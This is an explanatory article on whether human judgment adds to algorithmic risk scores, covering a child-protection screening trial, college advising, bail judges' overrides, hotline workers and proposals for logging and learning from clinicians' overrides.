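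The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Software randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it first appeared. In one group, the team heard the allegation, saw the children's scores and then discussed the case. In the other, the screen showed no score. Households reported again kept their assignment. Otherwise, many control families would eventually have received a score, as could happen in an earlier trial that randomised by team and day. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

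The researchers measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into a harm index, counting visits starting 30 days after the assignment.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
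| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Substance-related visits per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

The best-known result, the 21% fall in injury admissions, is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the effect on the harm index only just is. The researchers preregistered the index's six components, but not the method of combining them or the comparison of the worst 1%. If the true effect on the index matches their estimate, a second trial like this one would find a significant effect only about half the time. They found no significant change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

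The tool was temporarily unavailable for 11% of the children assigned to the score, and their outcomes were similar to those of the control group, which supports the result. The randomisation had small flaws. A coding error, which the analysis corrects for, affected some assignments, and the tool was available for 80 children in the control group.

Teams with the score investigated about as many families as teams without it, and they did not favour children with high scores for investigation. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than the corresponding children in the control group. Since the two groups started out alike, this is weak evidence (p < 0.1) that the children passed over by teams with the score were safer. Investigators, who did not receive the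 score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with the score, compared with 6% in the control group.

Workers may have had good reasons not to follow the score. The score predicted how much danger a child was in, not how much a visit would help. Child-protection workers had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. State law also requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history.

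The score may have helped by letting workers turn to information the model lacked. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The harm index fell by about 0.1 standard deviations when the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and not at all when they didn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the word lists themselves and words such as "prior" refer to history that the model already summarises.

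The effects on different groups of children are also uncertain. In the control group, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had a higher harm index than other children. Black children did too, but that estimate was imprecise. Access to the score appeared to reduce these gaps by 50% to 80%, but the reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers traced to an error in their use of a statistics command.

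Among children with below-median scores, teams that were not given the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams given the score investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

### Simulating a decision by the score alone

The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, partly because of the legal requirements. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share that workers investigated. They applied it to the control group, where outcomes were known under the workers' decisions:

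| Workers' decision | Rule's decision | Outcome used for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | The recorded outcome |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | The recorded outcome |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | The recorded outcome, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | The recorded harm minus an assumed benefit of investigation |

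The third row favours the rule, because it is based on the assumption that no child suffers when the rule cancels an investigation. In the fourth row, the researchers varied the assumed benefit of an investigation. When they assumed that an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, which they consider realistic, workers with the score did better than the rule's best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger assumed benefits, the two did about equally well.

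The paper's claim that workers with the score would outperform automation is therefore stronger than its evidence on harm. The automated rule is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't use the allegation and relies on a score that wasn't designed to make the decision. A better model might outperform both the rule and the workers with the score.

The simulation is more reliable on which children would be investigated under the rule, because that result doesn't depend on any assumed benefit. Following the rule would lead to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the score.

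Grimon and Mills also considered whether the county should require an investigation for the highest scores. In the control group, children who scored 20 but weren't investigated had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the score available, the figure was 0.1 (p = 0.070 for the difference). Workers with the score therefore seem to have found most of the children such a requirement would protect.

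Results can depend heavily on the setting. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* analyses an earlier trial, the first to randomise whether a judge received a pretrial risk assessment. It reports that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. The trial's early data suggested that the assessment's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary. The trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how others would use the assessment.

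### College advisers and what students tell them

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studies what people add to an algorithm in an advising programme at Georgia State University. The programme combined an early-warning system with regular reviews of students' degree plans and help from specially trained advisers. A randomised trial assigned 520 students to it and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher and about six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. None of the ten other institutions in the wider trial had significant positive effects.

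The trial measured the programme as a whole, so its results don't show how much the alerts or the advisers' judgment contributed. To examine the advisers' part, the researchers used logs of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers chose from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a schedule or referring a student to career counselling. They adapted the test that Alur and colleagues had used on bleeding patients to check whether receiving particular types of intervention was related to a student's later grades or continued enrolment, after accounting for the features available to an algorithm.

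Five types passed at the 5% level. On this basis, the researchers estimate that advisers plausibly targeted two out of three interventions using information the algorithm lacked. Passing the test is necessary for expert targeting but doesn't prove it. If an adviser flips a coin to decide which students to send to tutoring, and tutoring raises everyone's grades, tutoring will be related to grades even though she used no private information. If she instead sends the students who seem most determined, and tutoring does nothing, it will still be related to grades because she recognised determination, but she won't have helped anyone.

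An intervention counts as expertly targeted only if it works, it works better for some students than others, and the adviser uses her additional information to choose the students it helps more. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish this. A university could test it by recording which students advisers would choose for tutoring and then randomising who gets tutored. If the advisers have chosen well, tutoring will help the students they chose more than it helps other students with the same records.

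The advisers' written comments make the explanation more credible because they mention money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances. But comments were optional, and advisers left only 1,888. The researchers also had no access to the system's past risk scores or the details of its model, so they couldn't confirm exactly what information the model lacked.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

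In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured whether judges' overrides improved on an algorithm's bail recommendations. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

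A judge may override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Each judge had detained some defendants whom the algorithm would release, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this because the court assigned judges more or less at random. Suppose that when judges release 80% of defendants below some risk score, 14% of those released miss court or are rearrested, and that when judges release 90%, the figure is 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, the rate to expect if the algorithm released them all. Without using random assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

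An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded features. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Judges generally decided before the hearing, from a written report that contained the algorithm's inputs and some additional facts, so this information came mostly from the report rather than the defendant's demeanour. Judges who did worse gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to aggravating factors noted by a pretrial officer. They also detained more low-risk defendants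 after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

In a survey, the less accurate judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges placed more on mental health, drug use and financial resources. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, though the two groups had similar lengths of experience.

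To test the role of private information, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so what they added to those inputs was useful. The other judges did worse than their model, so what they added was mostly noise. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence on private information suggestive because the study had only 62 judges.

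These results are compatible with the child-protection trial, which measured how much a score improves people's decisions. The bail study measured whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. The private information also differed. The social workers knew the allegation, which often determines by law whether to investigate, while the judges had a few extra lines in a report.

### Recognising a wrong score

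People can also add something by rejecting scores that are wrong. Lee and colleagues report that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that child-welfare hotline workers followed a recommendation less often when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers may have heard something in the call that didn't fit the score, or noticed that the score didn't fit the family's record. Noticing a mismatch with the record is a useful check on faulty software, but it doesn't use information the model lacks.

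The direction of overrides matters too. Lee and colleagues describe another study of hotline workers, in which the shares of Black and white children investigated differed by 20% under the algorithm alone. The workers' judgment reduced that gap to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges more often overrode a recommended default to set harsher bond conditions when the defendant was Black.

A hospital can separate the effect of private features from that of a better reading of the chart by having two physicians assess each patient. One examines the patient and reads the chart, while the other only reads the chart. Both record what they would do before either sees the score. If the hospital randomly chooses which physician goes to the bedside, differences in skill average out, so any advantage of the bedside physicians must come from seeing the patient. Without such a comparison, even a large trial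 can leave the cause of its results unclear, as the trial of the CONCERN warning system did.

### What to log

An override rate is easy to collect but doesn't show whether overrides help. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Those figures could reflect useless alerts, careless clinicians or good judgment. To tell which, a hospital needs a fuller record of each case:

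| What to record | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Intended decision and estimated probability | Before the score appears | Estimating how the physician would do alone |
| Score, model version and inputs received | When the score appears | Estimating how the model would do alone |
| Final decision and reason for any override | When the physician decides | Finding out what prompts overrides |
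| Outcome, and how the hospital learned it | Later | Checking the decisions and finding missing outcomes |

Singh and colleagues list five sources of overrides that could serve as a menu of reasons for clinicians to choose from. The clinician may know something about the patient that the system doesn't, or disagree about the same facts. She may also lack time or staff, have to follow a local protocol, or feel unable to carry out the recommendation. A hospital should add the patient's wishes to the menu. Only the first reason is a private feature that helps predict the outcome.

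Stated reasons can be excuses, so the hospital has to check them against outcomes. Suppose a physician overrides the model for some patients with a score of 20%. If she is choosing at random, about 20% of those patients will have an event. With ten overrides, at least five patients would need to have an event before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 50 overrides, 16 would be enough. The check is fair only if her decision doesn't affect the outcome. Where either decision would be acceptable, the hospital can follow the model in a small random share of the cases she wants to override and compare the results.

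Evaluating one person's overrides takes many cases. The bail study averaged about 610 cases and 110 overrides per judge, and its estimates were still too imprecise to identify most of the good judges individually. A hospital can learn sooner by pooling data across physicians and sorting overrides by reason and type of patient. It may find, for example, that overrides based on pallor are usually right and those based on a patient's manner are not.

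A recurring reason may be worth adding to the model's inputs, but only if it predicts the outcome. Judges in the bail study often reacted to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

### Training the model on overrides

Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, propose using overrides to train the model itself. They treat each one as a comparison in which a clinician preferred her own action, a′, to the recommendation, r. This resembles the way developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. In simplified form, the model assumes that

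P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)])

Here R is the value of an action, which the model has to learn, and σ turns any number into a probability. The clinician's capability is κ, and β gives more weight to more capable clinicians. In the full version, R also depends on the patient's state and on how the clinic gets paid.

The weights are meant to prevent what the researchers call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override a recommendation to start a heart-failure drug because they have never prescribed it. A system that counts everyone equally learns to stop making the recommendation. If the 35 count for 0.2 each and the 15 experienced clinicians who accept the recommendation count for 1 each, the weighted count is 15 to 7 in favour of the drug.

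But the method may undervalue clinicians who have private information, because it measures capability by how well the model can predict a clinician's decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with identical records, a model without data on pallor can correctly predict the decisions of a physician who admits only the 250 pale patients at most 75% of the time. It can perfectly predict those of a colleague who sends everyone home without looking at them, so the method would rate him as more capable and learn more from him. Singh and colleagues plan to expand the model's inputs when overrides come from private information, but their system has to infer this from patterns of overrides, and asking physicians for their reasons would be more direct.

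The model can also learn habits that have nothing to do with patients' welfare. If the most trusted clinicians share a bad habit, the weights amplify it. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking appears to endorse them. Once the system stops making a recommendation, clinicians have no way to override the omission, so the system gets no evidence that dropping the recommendation was wrong. Singh and colleagues suggest checking the trained model against patient outcomes and occasionally bringing back dropped recommendations, but they have not yet reported results. The outcome check requires a causal analysis, because patients whose clinicians override a recommendation may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show.

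The hospital has to repeat its tests after retraining the model or adding an input by hand, because an override that used to be right can become a mistake. A physician who has learned to multiply the odds by four for pallor correctly raises a score of 20% to 50%. Once the model includes pallor, it gives the same patient a score of 50%. If nobody tells her about the change, she will multiply the odds by four again and put the risk at 80%.
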